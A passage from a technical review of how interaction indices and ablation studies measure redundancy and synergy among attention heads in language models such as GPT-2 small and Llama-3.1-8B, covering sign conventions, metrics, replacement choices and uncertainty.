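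A better test changes the input and checks the result. In a trick version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it wrong 92% of the time, and SPEX found a strong four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would help show whether the effect needs all four.

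ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that large interactions tend to be hierarchical. When a group had one of the largest Fourier coefficients, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member did too. ProxySPEX therefore fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs under random masks. These are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in two tests. Its reconstructions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a sparse linear regression used here without interactions.

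Some of this hierarchy comes from the coding. An AND looks perfectly hierarchical in Fourier terms even though no smaller group of its inputs has any effect on its own. Trees suit such functions because they split on one input at a time, and each split improves the prediction. They are less suited to a five-way XOR, where no single split helps. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

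ProxySPEX also returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add an optional correction that estimates the interactions in what the trees failed to fit. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy as the number of players grows, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. In medium-sized games, they found that it helped with larger groups only with more than 10,000 runs.

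### Pruning the heads of Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues used the same algorithm on attention heads. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, on the 231 high-school US history questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The players were the 96 heads in one of three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 or 30–32), and all other heads stayed on. The value of a coalition was the model's accuracy on the first 120 questions, which left 111 for testing.

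For each group of layers, they scored 5,000 random coalitions, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. They zeroed the output of every ablated head and scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate, for example doubling their outputs if half the layer's heads were ablated. They then fitted LASSO and ProxySPEX to the scores and used each fit to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. As a further baseline, they took the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size.

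The models pruned with ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. Butler, Kang and colleagues also report that this pruning can raise accuracy above the intact model's. One test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, and an accuracy of around 70% would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a small lead in one comparison would be weak evidence. The consistent lead is better evidence that interactions help predict which heads a model can do without, although all nine comparisons use the same questions.

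The fitted coefficients also show how the heads' effects change with depth. Butler and colleagues add up the squared Fourier coefficients for single heads, for groups within one layer and for groups that span layers. In the early layers, single heads accounted for most of the total. Interactions had a larger share in deeper layers, and most of that share came from heads in the same layer, even though only 1,488 of the 4,560 pairs among the 96 heads are in the same layer. Squaring removes the sign, so the increase could come from redundancy, synergy or both.

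The scaling step alone is unlikely to explain why interactions increase with depth, because Butler and colleagues scaled all three groups of layers in the same way. Scaling does create some interactions, since it makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are on. But if the effects of 32 heads were otherwise additive, scaling would turn only about 3% of the variance into interactions when each head is on with probability 1/2.

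### Choosing the players and their replacements

Words and sentences are natural units of a text, but a network has no single natural division into parts. Researchers can switch off whole layers, heads, neurons or SAE features, and their choice determines which interactions they can find. If we treat heads A and B in the toy model as one player, the model has two players that both have to be on, and we can no longer see the redundancy between A and B. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) measures interactions at a coarse level by ablating attention heads and selected MLP units, which it calls anchors, separately and then together. In the medical model AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This number measures the interaction between the two sets, but not the interactions within either set.

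The replacement for a missing player also changes. A text with some words masked is still an input that someone could give the model, and BERT is trained to fill in masked words. A head is replaced with an activation, and a combination of zeroed and doubled heads may not arise from any prompt. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, point out that removing heads can change the overall size of a token's representation, so their pruning method rescales it to correct the size. This does not restore the missing information.

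### From one prediction to a whole task

Studies of inputs usually explain one output, such as the logit for a positive review. The words differ from text to text, so there is no fixed set of players to average over. Heads are the same for every prompt, so researchers can define v as performance on a whole dataset. The result then depends on which dataset they choose. *Shapley Head Pruning* calculated the Shapley values of heads in a multilingual model from its accuracy on 512 examples per language. One head in layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. An average over all 15 would have hidden its use in Swahili.

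Interactions can cancel in the same way. If two heads are substitutes on half of the questions and are both needed on the other half, their interaction in the average score may be 0. Accuracy, like probability, can also make heads appear to interact when their logit contributions are additive.

Some values measure attention patterns rather than performance. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes Harsanyi dividends from the entropy of these patterns, meaning how unpredictable the heads' most-attended tokens are. These dividends describe how the attention of several heads varies together. They would be the same even if later layers did not use those heads' outputs, so they cannot replace dividends from ablations.

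### Heads that feed other heads

Masking one word leaves the other words of a text unchanged, but ablating an early head changes the input of every later layer, so a later head may behave differently even though it was not ablated. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which removing early heads impaired both basic and complex syntax, while removing late heads impaired only complex dependencies. Heads outside the studied set can also react to an ablation, as the backup name movers do in the IOI task.

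Two heads can have a joint effect because one supplies information to the other, or because both contribute to the same later step. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found examples of both among ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that do the same job, such as two name movers or two S-inhibition heads, were mostly redundant. Pairs with one head from each of two successive steps early in the circuit were mostly synergistic.

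Interpretability researchers also use "interaction" for the communication itself, that is, for one component reading another's output. This differs from non-additivity, which is what interaction indices measure. In the toy model, suppose A and B are in the same layer and C reads from both:

| Pair | Does one head read the other? | Second difference, third head off | Second difference, third head on |
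|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | no | 0 | −1 |
| A, C | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | yes | 1 | 0 |

A and B interact even though neither passes information to the other. C reads A's output, but A and C do not interact when B is on, because B supplies the same information.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measure interaction in the communication sense. Their score for an earlier component and a later head is how much the component's output makes the head's attention scores vary across token positions. Calculating it takes only one normal run of the model. To test the scores, they removed each component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within layers, the scores ranked the components' effects well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 in models of 160 million to 6.9 billion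 parameters. This supports using the scores to measure how much later parts depend on one component, but the test did not compare joint removals with separate ones, so it provides no evidence about non-additivity.

Strong communication between components may also have little to do with the task. When Chen and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's answer on the IOI task back through the model, components in the first layer received high credit. Their credit hardly changed on similar prompts without the repeated name, while the credit of heads known to matter for the task fell sharply.

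Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the within-layer interactions in Llama-3.1-8B cannot come from one head using another's output. They must come from the scaling, the accuracy metric, or the way later parts of the network process the heads' combined output. Repeating the experiment without scaling, and with the logit of the correct answer instead of accuracy as the score, would help separate these causes.

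## Reading the sign and size of an interaction between ablated components

Two papers can ablate the same pair of heads, get the same scores and still report interactions of opposite sign. One paper may score what the heads achieve when intact, and the other the harm of removing them. Grabisch and colleagues define a *dual game* that converts the first convention into the second:

$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

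N is the set of all studied components, so v*(S) is the damage from ablating S in an otherwise intact model. The three-head toy model fails when C is off, or when A and B are both off. Its damage is therefore c + ab − abc, where each letter is now 1 if that head is ablated, a change of convention that swaps AND and OR.

### Why pairs change sign and triples do not

Take a pair i and j. Let R be the other components that are already ablated and T the other components that are still intact. In the second difference of the damage, the v(N) terms cancel:

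$$\begin{aligned}
&v^*(R \cup \{i,j\}) - v^*(R \cup \{i\}) - v^*(R \cup \{j\}) + v^*(R)\\
&\quad = -v(T) + v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{i,j\})
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the ordinary second difference in context T, multiplied by −1.

For larger groups, it helps to separate two changes. Scoring harm instead of achievement multiplies every joint effect by −1. Listing the ablated components instead of the intact ones multiplies it by −1 once for each member of the group. Together they give

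$$\Delta_S v^*(R) = (-1)^{|S|+1}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

The factor is −1 for pairs and +1 for single components and triples.

The dual game also swaps small contexts for large ones, because when few components are ablated, many are intact. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices weight small and large contexts symmetrically, so the swap has no effect on them and both are only multiplied by (−1)^(|S|+1). Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) state this rule for the Shapley interaction index in *Bi-capacities Part II*. Marichal and Mathonet (2009) derive it in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* for an extension of the Banzhaf interaction index to inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. In the toy model, the score of AB changes from −1/2 to 1/2, the scores of AC and BC change from 1/2 to −1/2, and the score of the triple stays at −1.

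Marichal and Mathonet add that a game equal to its own dual has an index of 0 for every group with an even number of members. Majority voting among three players is such a game, because any two players can win and removing any two causes a loss, so its pairs score 0 even though they interact in every context.

Indices that give more weight to small contexts do not follow the simple rule. The order-2 Shapley–Taylor score of A and B is −1/3 when computed from presence and 2/3 when computed from damage. Efficient indices can also score single components differently in the two games. Head C has a Shapley value of 2/3 in both, but its order-2 n-Shapley score is 1/6 from presence and 7/6 from damage, because the pair terms subtracted from the Shapley value change sign.

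### Dividends of the nearly empty and the nearly intact model

The difference is greatest for dividends, which use only one context. A pair's dividend in the damage game is

$$m^*(ij) = -\left[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})\right]$$

This is the external interaction index with its sign reversed. All the other components are on in each of these four runs, whereas the ordinary dividend m(ij) comes from runs in which they are all off. In the toy model, the ordinary dividends of AB, AC and BC are 0, 1 and 1, and those of the damage game are 1, 0 and 0. For dividends, changing the convention therefore changes which interactions appear as well as their signs. The ordinary dividends show the dependence of A and B on C, while those of the damage game show the redundancy between A and B.

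Ablation studies mostly work near the intact model, running it first in full, then with each of two components ablated alone, and then with both ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from ablating a group equals the sum of the damages from ablating each member alone, plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. These cross-interactions are the dividends of the damage game.

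### A table for reading the sign

The meaning of a reported sign depends on whether higher values are better and whether the author lists the intact or the ablated components.

| Reported quantity | Helpful components that replace each other | Helpful components that need each other | Triple, compared with the presence convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, by set of intact components (presence) | − | + | same sign |
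| Performance, by set of ablated components | − | + | opposite sign |
| Loss, by set of intact components | + | − | opposite sign |
| Loss or damage, by set of ablated components (damage) | + | − | same sign |

The discrete derivative in *Faith-Shap* belongs in the first row, as does the index in *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), which concerns decisions with several criteria. In that paper, a positive index roughly means that two criteria combine like a minimum, so both must be good, and a negative index means that they combine like a maximum.

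Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the conventions in the first and last rows in the same paper. Their interaction of −2.281 between head 9.9 and the rest of GPT-2 small follows the presence convention, while their cross-interaction of +0.26 between backup head 10.2 and the primary name movers follows the damage convention. Despite their opposite signs, both values are consistent with some heads being able to compensate for others.

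The last column of the table gives the sign of a triple's interaction index, but the sign alone does not show how the components interact. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) notes that a triple's index alternates in sign as the number of members needed for success grows. In a three-player game, the triple scores +1 if any one player is enough, −2 if any two are enough, and +1 if all three are necessary. Complete substitutes and complete complements therefore get the same score in either convention.

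### Backup and suppression in the IOI circuit

Even for pairs, the table assumes that both components help. Erramilli tested three groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task: the three primary name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference used as the metric. Erramilli ablated whole groups, alone and together, on 128 pairs of names under eight prompt conditions (four wordings, each with the names in two orders). Erramilli ran the study once with mean ablation and once with zero ablation.

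With mean ablation on the original wording, removing the primary heads caused a drop of 0.463 logits, and removing the backup heads caused a drop of 0.350. If the effects were additive, removing both groups would cause a drop of 0.813. The measured drop was 1.869, so the interaction was about +1.06 in the damage convention.

Averaged over all eight conditions, removing the primary heads cost 0.304 logits, and removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270. The two effects together should have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, which gives an interaction of +1.830. These figures also give the effect of ablating each group when the other is already off:

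| Ablated group | Other group | Damage with the other group on | Damage with the other group off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Backup | 0.463 | 1.519 |
| Backup | Primary | 0.350 | 1.406 |
| Primary | Negative | 0.304 | 2.134 |
| Negative | Primary | −2.270 | −0.440 |

(The first two rows are for the original wording and the last two are averages over the eight conditions.)

Both interactions are positive because removing the primary heads hurts performance more once the other group is gone, but the reasons differ. The backup heads supply the correct name themselves, so they matter more without the primary heads. The negative heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. When the primary heads are gone, the negative heads have less to suppress, so removing them helps little.

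Evidence from attention supports this account of the negative heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input that these heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts with unrelated names. The negative heads then no longer favoured the correct name over the repeated one. The difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

The primary heads' damage of 0.304 therefore greatly understates their contribution. Removing them when the negative heads are already off does 2.134 logits of damage. When the negative heads are on, their opposing effect shrinks as the primary heads are removed, which offsets most of the loss. A positive interaction in the damage convention can mean that one group takes over the function of another that was removed, but it can also mean that a group opposing the removed one now has a weaker effect.

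In Erramilli's data, the signs of the groups' separate effects distinguish the two cases, since the backup heads help and the negative heads hurt. The sign does not distinguish every individual head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 11.2, which Wang and colleagues had placed in the backup group, hurts task performance in the intact model. Its effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24 when the primary name movers are ablated, and that of negative head 10.7 changes from −1.25 to +0.27. Both heads have a harmful separate effect, a positive interaction and a helpful effect after the ablation, so researchers need to examine what each head attends to and writes to tell their roles apart.

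Serial dependence can also produce interactions of either sign. The S-inhibition heads use information from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of these heads have negative cross-interactions in the damage convention. The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads, and ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that both negative heads do. But all eight pairs of S-inhibition and negative heads have positive cross-interactions. The signs differ because the second difference is negative when a helpful effect shrinks and positive when a harmful effect shrinks.

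### How the metric can create a sign

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, whatever the other does, and only the two names can follow the prompt. A logit difference of x then gives the correct name a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The heads do not interact in logits, but in the presence convention they have these second differences on other metrics:

| Logit difference with both heads off | In logits | In probability | In log-probability |
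|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0, the first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second raises it only to 0.98, so the heads look redundant. If the logit difference starts at −4, the first head raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 and the second raises it to 0.50, so they look synergistic. In log-probability, they look redundant from every starting point because the curve always flattens as the logit difference rises. The problem is worse with accuracy. If the logit difference starts at −1, either head alone makes the answer correct, and the interaction is −1. If it starts at −3, the answer is correct only with both heads, and the interaction is +1.

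In a prompt set that mixes easy and hard examples, two heads whose effects add in logits could therefore appear redundant on some examples and synergistic on others. An author who reports interactions in probabilities should at least check that they have the same sign in logits.

Some interactions survive any reasonable change of metric. If a component helps in one context and hurts in another, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove the interaction or reverse its sign on that prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a likely case. They resampled the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small:

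| Ablated heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

On average, the outside heads help by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact and hurt by about 1.08 logits when it is ablated. Ablating all the heads did less harm than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the average.

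The sign of the primary–backup interaction is less robust to the choice of metric. Each group helps whether or not the other is present, so a metric that compressed low scores enough could make their effects additive. The sign therefore applies to logit differences, which are a sensible scale for this task but not the only one.

### How the replacement affects sign and size

The measured interaction also depends on the values that replace the components' outputs. For the score x·y, where x and y are the outputs of two heads, replacing them with x′ and y′ gives a second difference of (x − x′)(y − y′). If the outputs are 3 and 2 and both means are 1, replacing each output with its mean gives (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2.

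| Replacement | x′, y′ | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Values from another prompt | 4, 1 | −1 |

The computation is the same in every row. The sign changes in the last row because the replacement raises one output and lowers the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general version for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it:

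$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, δ_B is the corresponding change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the score as a function of the residual stream. The choice of replacement affects δ_M and δ_B, and the choice of metric affects H̄. The interaction is small if the component and its bypass barely change, or if the score is linear between the clean and corrupted values. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

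The corrupted prompt partly determines which heads appear to interact. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.509. When they swapped the two names instead, the correlation was 0.919 and the interactions nearly vanished. A swapped prompt still repeats a name, so heads that detect repetition should change little. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, although one of them ranked second with unrelated names. A small measured interaction can therefore mean that the two prompts were too similar to reveal a larger one.

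Benchmarks can have the same limitation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, because the compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Success on such benchmarks is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained models.

The main result in Erramilli's study holds under both mean and zero ablation. All three group interactions are positive, and their order by size is the same in all eight conditions. The effects of removing each group alone are less stable. With zero ablation, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.335, and removing them together with the primary heads raised it by 0.769. Since the interaction was 1.681, removing the primary heads alone must have raised the logit difference by about 0.115. With mean ablation, removing the primary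 heads alone lowered it by 0.304, although their interaction with the negative heads was nearly the same.

### Units, ratios and the number of head pairs

An interaction measured in logits can be converted directly into odds. A difference of 1.83 logits multiplies the odds between the two names by e^1.83, or about 6.2. Whether this changes the model's answer depends on how strongly the intact model favours the correct name. If it favours that name by 1.5 logits, the additive prediction for removing the primary and backup heads leaves the name ahead by 0.69, while the measured damage puts it behind by 0.37. If the lead starts at 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured, the same damage would leave the correct name well ahead.

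Logits from different models or tasks may not be comparable, so researchers sometimes divide the joint damage by the sum of the separate damages. This ratio has no units, but it can mislead when effects are small or negative. For the perfect substitutes A and B, with C on, the ratio is 1/0, which is undefined. For Erramilli's primary and backup groups it is 1.869/0.813 = 2.3, and for the primary and negative groups it is −0.136/−1.966 = 0.07. Readers would normally take a ratio above 1 as redundancy and one below 1 as synergy, but the joint damage minus the sum is positive for both pairs. The difference is safer to report, along with the separate effects.

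Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores also removes units. Marichal and Mathonet define a normalized index that does this and lies between −1 and 1. For on-off components, it is a group's ±1 coefficient divided by the standard deviation over all coalitions. In the toy model, it is −0.26 for A and B and +0.26 for A and C. Squaring either value gives the variance share of 1/15, so the index contains the same information about size and keeps the sign. It still depends on which coalitions the experimenter samples, because they determine the standard deviation.

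Larger groups also have more opportunities to interact. Erramilli therefore divides each interaction by the number of possible pairs with one head from each group:

| Groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation | Head pairs | Per pair, mean / zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup | 1.08 | 1.27 | 24 | 0.045 / 0.053 |
| Primary and negative | 1.83 | 1.68 | 6 | 0.305 / 0.28 |
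| Backup and negative | 0.5 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.031 / 0.032 |

Per pair, the primary–negative interaction is 6.8 times the primary–backup interaction with mean ablation and 5.3 times with zero ablation, so group size does not explain why the primary–negative interaction is larger.

The per-pair figure is only an average, and Erramilli warns against assigning it to individual pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs is also a problem because a group interaction is the sum of the damage dividends of every set that contains at least one head from each group. Three primary and eight backup heads form 7 × 255 = 1,785 such sets, and only 24 of them are pairs. If the backup heads take over only when all three primary heads are gone, the pairs contribute nothing and the whole interaction comes from larger sets, so dividing it by 24 gives a number that doesn't describe any pair.

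### Uncertainty and the third group

The 95% confidence interval for the primary–negative interaction is 1.569 to 2.076 with mean ablation. Erramilli calculated it by resampling both the wordings and the name pairs. This is better than resampling names alone, because wording may affect every name in the same way. With only four wordings, the interval is weak evidence of how the interaction would vary over a wide range of sentences.

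Comparing two interactions requires an interval for their difference. With zero ablation, the interval for the primary–negative interaction is 1.474 to 1.889 and the one for the primary–backup interaction is 1.013 to 1.558. These intervals overlap, but both interactions come from the same prompts, so they share much of their variation. The interval for the difference is 0.207 to 0.611, which excludes 0.

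After accounting for the three groups' separate effects and pair interactions, Erramilli found a three-way residual of 0.319 logits with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation. The interaction between any two groups would therefore change by that amount if the third group were already ablated. With zero ablation, this change is larger than the entire backup–negative interaction of 0.518, so the size of that interaction is meaningful only if we also specify whether the primary heads are ablated.

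### Gain in held-out prediction

A large interaction between complete groups may matter little for ordinary ablations that remove only some of their heads. Erramilli tested this with 240 random subsets of the same 13 heads, using mean ablation, one wording and 256 name pairs. The baseline model predicted the damage from the number of heads ablated in each group, with a flexible curve for each group and no interactions. Erramilli then added products of the fractions ablated in two groups and tested each model on subsets left out of the fit:

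| Model | Mean absolute error (logits) | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| + primary × backup | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| + primary × negative | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| + backup × negative | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| + all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The primary–backup interaction is more than half as large as the primary–negative one when whole groups are off, but it adds only 0.022 to R², compared with 0.135 for the primary–negative interaction. It reduces mean error by 0.008 logits, an improvement that is small but unlikely to be chance, given the interval of 0.006 to 0.010. The backup–negative term brings no detectable improvement.

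Erramilli attributes the contrast to the choice of subsets, since few of them remove nearly all of both groups. The form of the added term may also contribute, because a product assumes that ablating one of the three primary heads and half of the backup heads produces a sixth of the full interaction. If the backup heads respond only after most of the primary heads are ablated, a product fits poorly and the gain in R² understates the interaction. The gain measures how useful a given term is for a given distribution of ablations, so it cannot replace the direct measurement.

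Pair terms do not always improve predictions. Erramilli also studied Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but pushed activations in eight layers along directions that separate harmful from benign prompts instead of ablating components. The metric compared the log-probabilities of four ways to begin a refusal with those of four ways to begin complying. An additive model with 20 parameters predicted the effects of 128 new combinations of pushes on 224 new prompts with an R² of 0.9829. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised R² to only 0.9835 and increased the mean absolute error by 0.29%.

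The interval for the change in error runs from 3.56% worse to 5.65% better. Erramilli had set 5% as the smallest improvement of practical interest, so the data do not quite exclude a useful gain. The result also applies only to these directions and to pushes of this size. In a smooth model, halving two small pushes roughly halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction, so effects that add under moderate pushes may not add under full ablation. The choice of directions also matters, because Erramilli's tests on compiled programs show that whether a computation needs pair terms can depend on the coordinates used.

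## Can one signed score separate synergy from redundancy?

Even when the convention, metric and replacement are fixed, an interaction index averages a pair's joint effect over contexts. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue that a single signed number therefore cannot show how two components work together. Both components may be needed in one context, while either is enough in another. These opposite effects can cancel, so pairs that work in different ways can get the same score.

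In three-player majority voting, each pair has a second difference of 1 when the third player is absent and −1 when the third player is present. These cancel, so the pair's Shapley interaction index is 0, the same as for two components whose effects add. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often trained models contain such pairs or whether the proposed replacement does better.

### The three-way XOR example

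Aghilar and colleagues prove their main theorem for a different case, a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three input bits are 1. The bits are the players, and masking a bit replaces it with a random one. Replacing it with 0 instead would give different dividends. The expected output is 1/2 whenever at least one bit is masked, and it is the true output, 0 or 1, when all three are visible. All single and pair dividends are therefore 0, and the triple's dividend is +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input.

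According to the theorem, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0 "at order two", while the Shapley interaction index gives ±1/4. The definitions give different values for the first two:

| Index | Each pair's share of the triple's dividend | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 1/3 | ±1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
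| Any of the first three, order 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row follows from Dhamdhere and colleagues' rule, which splits a three-way effect equally among its three pairs, and the second follows from the dividend formula in *Faith-Shap*. The zeros are correct only if the maximum order is at least three, in which case the scores also include the triple, with its full ±1/2. Every index in the table that stops at pairs retains the effect.

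This suggests an obvious response to the theorem, which is to report triples as well as pairs. That is correct in principle, but it can take a lot of computation, because three inputs need only one additional number while GPT-2 small's 144 heads need 487,344.

Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to this XOR example and others in which every dividend below order three is 0, and say that it is not a universal impossibility result. The XOR example also contains no redundancy. It shows that a pairwise report can spread a three-way effect over pairs, but majority voting is a better example of synergy and redundancy cancelling.

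The sign of the pair scores is a more serious problem. On half of the inputs each pair scores −1/4, which a reader would take for redundancy, although no bit is useful without the other two on any input. This happens because the value function v is the model's output, and the correct output is sometimes 0. If v is minus the squared error instead, masking any bit lowers v by 1/2 on average, and the triple's dividend is always +1/2. Each pair then has a Shapley interaction index of +1/4, which has the right sign. Aghilar and colleagues compute the signed indices from outputs but their own scores from squared error, so part of the contrast between the two comes from the different value functions.

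### Minimum, standalone and maximum gains

Their replacement, Stochastic Hi-Fi, reports three numbers for each component. Write G_i(C) for the gain from adding component i to context C. The *unique* part is the smallest gain in any context, and the other two parts use the standalone gain, measured with every other studied component off:

$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\emptyset)$$

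R is the *redundant* part and S the *synergistic* part, and the three add up to the largest gain. The terms come from partial information decomposition, which splits up the information that several sources provide about a target. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues introduced this version in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024). Their method retrains a model for each set of inputs, so it measures what a model could learn from them. Stochastic Hi-Fi instead masks parts of one fixed model, so it measures what that model uses.

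The definitions work well on simple gates but less well on the three-head model:

| Component | Gains across contexts | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that always adds 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either input of OR | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either input of AND | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head A | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Heads A and C get the same profile, although B can replace A and nothing can replace C. A's redundancy doesn't appear in the profile because A has no standalone gain to lose. The Shapley value, a single number, separates them, assigning 1/6 to A and 2/3 to C.

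For pairs, Stochastic Hi-Fi uses the extremes of the second difference across contexts. In the presence convention, S_ij is the largest positive value, and R_ij is the size of the most negative value. Each is 0 if the second difference never has that sign. The substitutes A and B get S = 0 and R = 1, while A and C get S = 1 and R = 0. Two voters get 1 for both scores, which distinguishes them from two components that never interact.

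Two numbers per pair are still a coarse summary. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) aims to split causal effects completely, including effects in language models, but the number of possible combinations of redundancy and synergy grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

### Ten heads on the IOI task

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of GPT-2 small: the three primary name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They scored all 1,024 coalitions by logit difference on 30 prompts, and repeated this for five samples of prompts. They replaced the output of each head outside the coalition with its mean over sentences with unrelated names. In the empty coalition, all ten heads are ablated and the other 134 are intact.

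This affects how to interpret the standalone gain, the gain from restoring one head to the damaged model. The paper equates it with the head's activation-patching score and describes heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to patching. But name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which are all off when a name mover is restored alone, so ablating a name mover in the intact model could give a very different result.

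Averages over the pairs in each group are as follows:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy S | Redundancy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
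| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The clearest results fit the known circuit. In that circuit, S-inhibition heads use the induction head's signal, and duplicate-token and induction heads both signal the repeated name. However, a signed index would also separate these cases. If R is 0, the second difference isn't negative in any context, so no weighted average over contexts can be negative.

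The induction head and the name movers are a better test because their synergy and redundancy are almost equal and would nearly cancel in a difference. But the figures are averages over three pairs, so one pair could be synergistic and another redundant without any single pair being both. The paper's map of head pairs doesn't settle this because it plots S − R, a single signed number that would be 0 for two majority voters.

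Some of the paper's descriptions conflict with its numbers. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as redundancy-dominated, but pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy. It also gives +0.193 as the S − R of the most synergistic pair, heads 5.5 and 7.3. That pair belongs to a group of four whose average is 0.380, so at least one other pair in the group must score higher.

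The pattern is less clear in an extension to 26 heads. The 12 pairs of a duplicate-token head and an induction head average 0.198 for synergy and 0.244 for redundancy. The extension also includes the negative name movers, whose pairs with S-inhibition heads have an average S − R of −0.877. This score is negative because the negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are on. Aghilar and colleagues interpret it as redundancy, but the two kinds of head do not substitute for each other.

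Head 10.7's individual profile also shows that splitting one signed score into two numbers does not distinguish substitution from opposition. Restoring the head to a model with all 26 heads off raises the logit difference by 1.052, while restoring it in its worst context lowers the logit difference by 2.016. The gap of 3.068 counts as redundancy and is the highest value of any head, even though the head changes from helpful to harmful.

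### What an extreme value can hide

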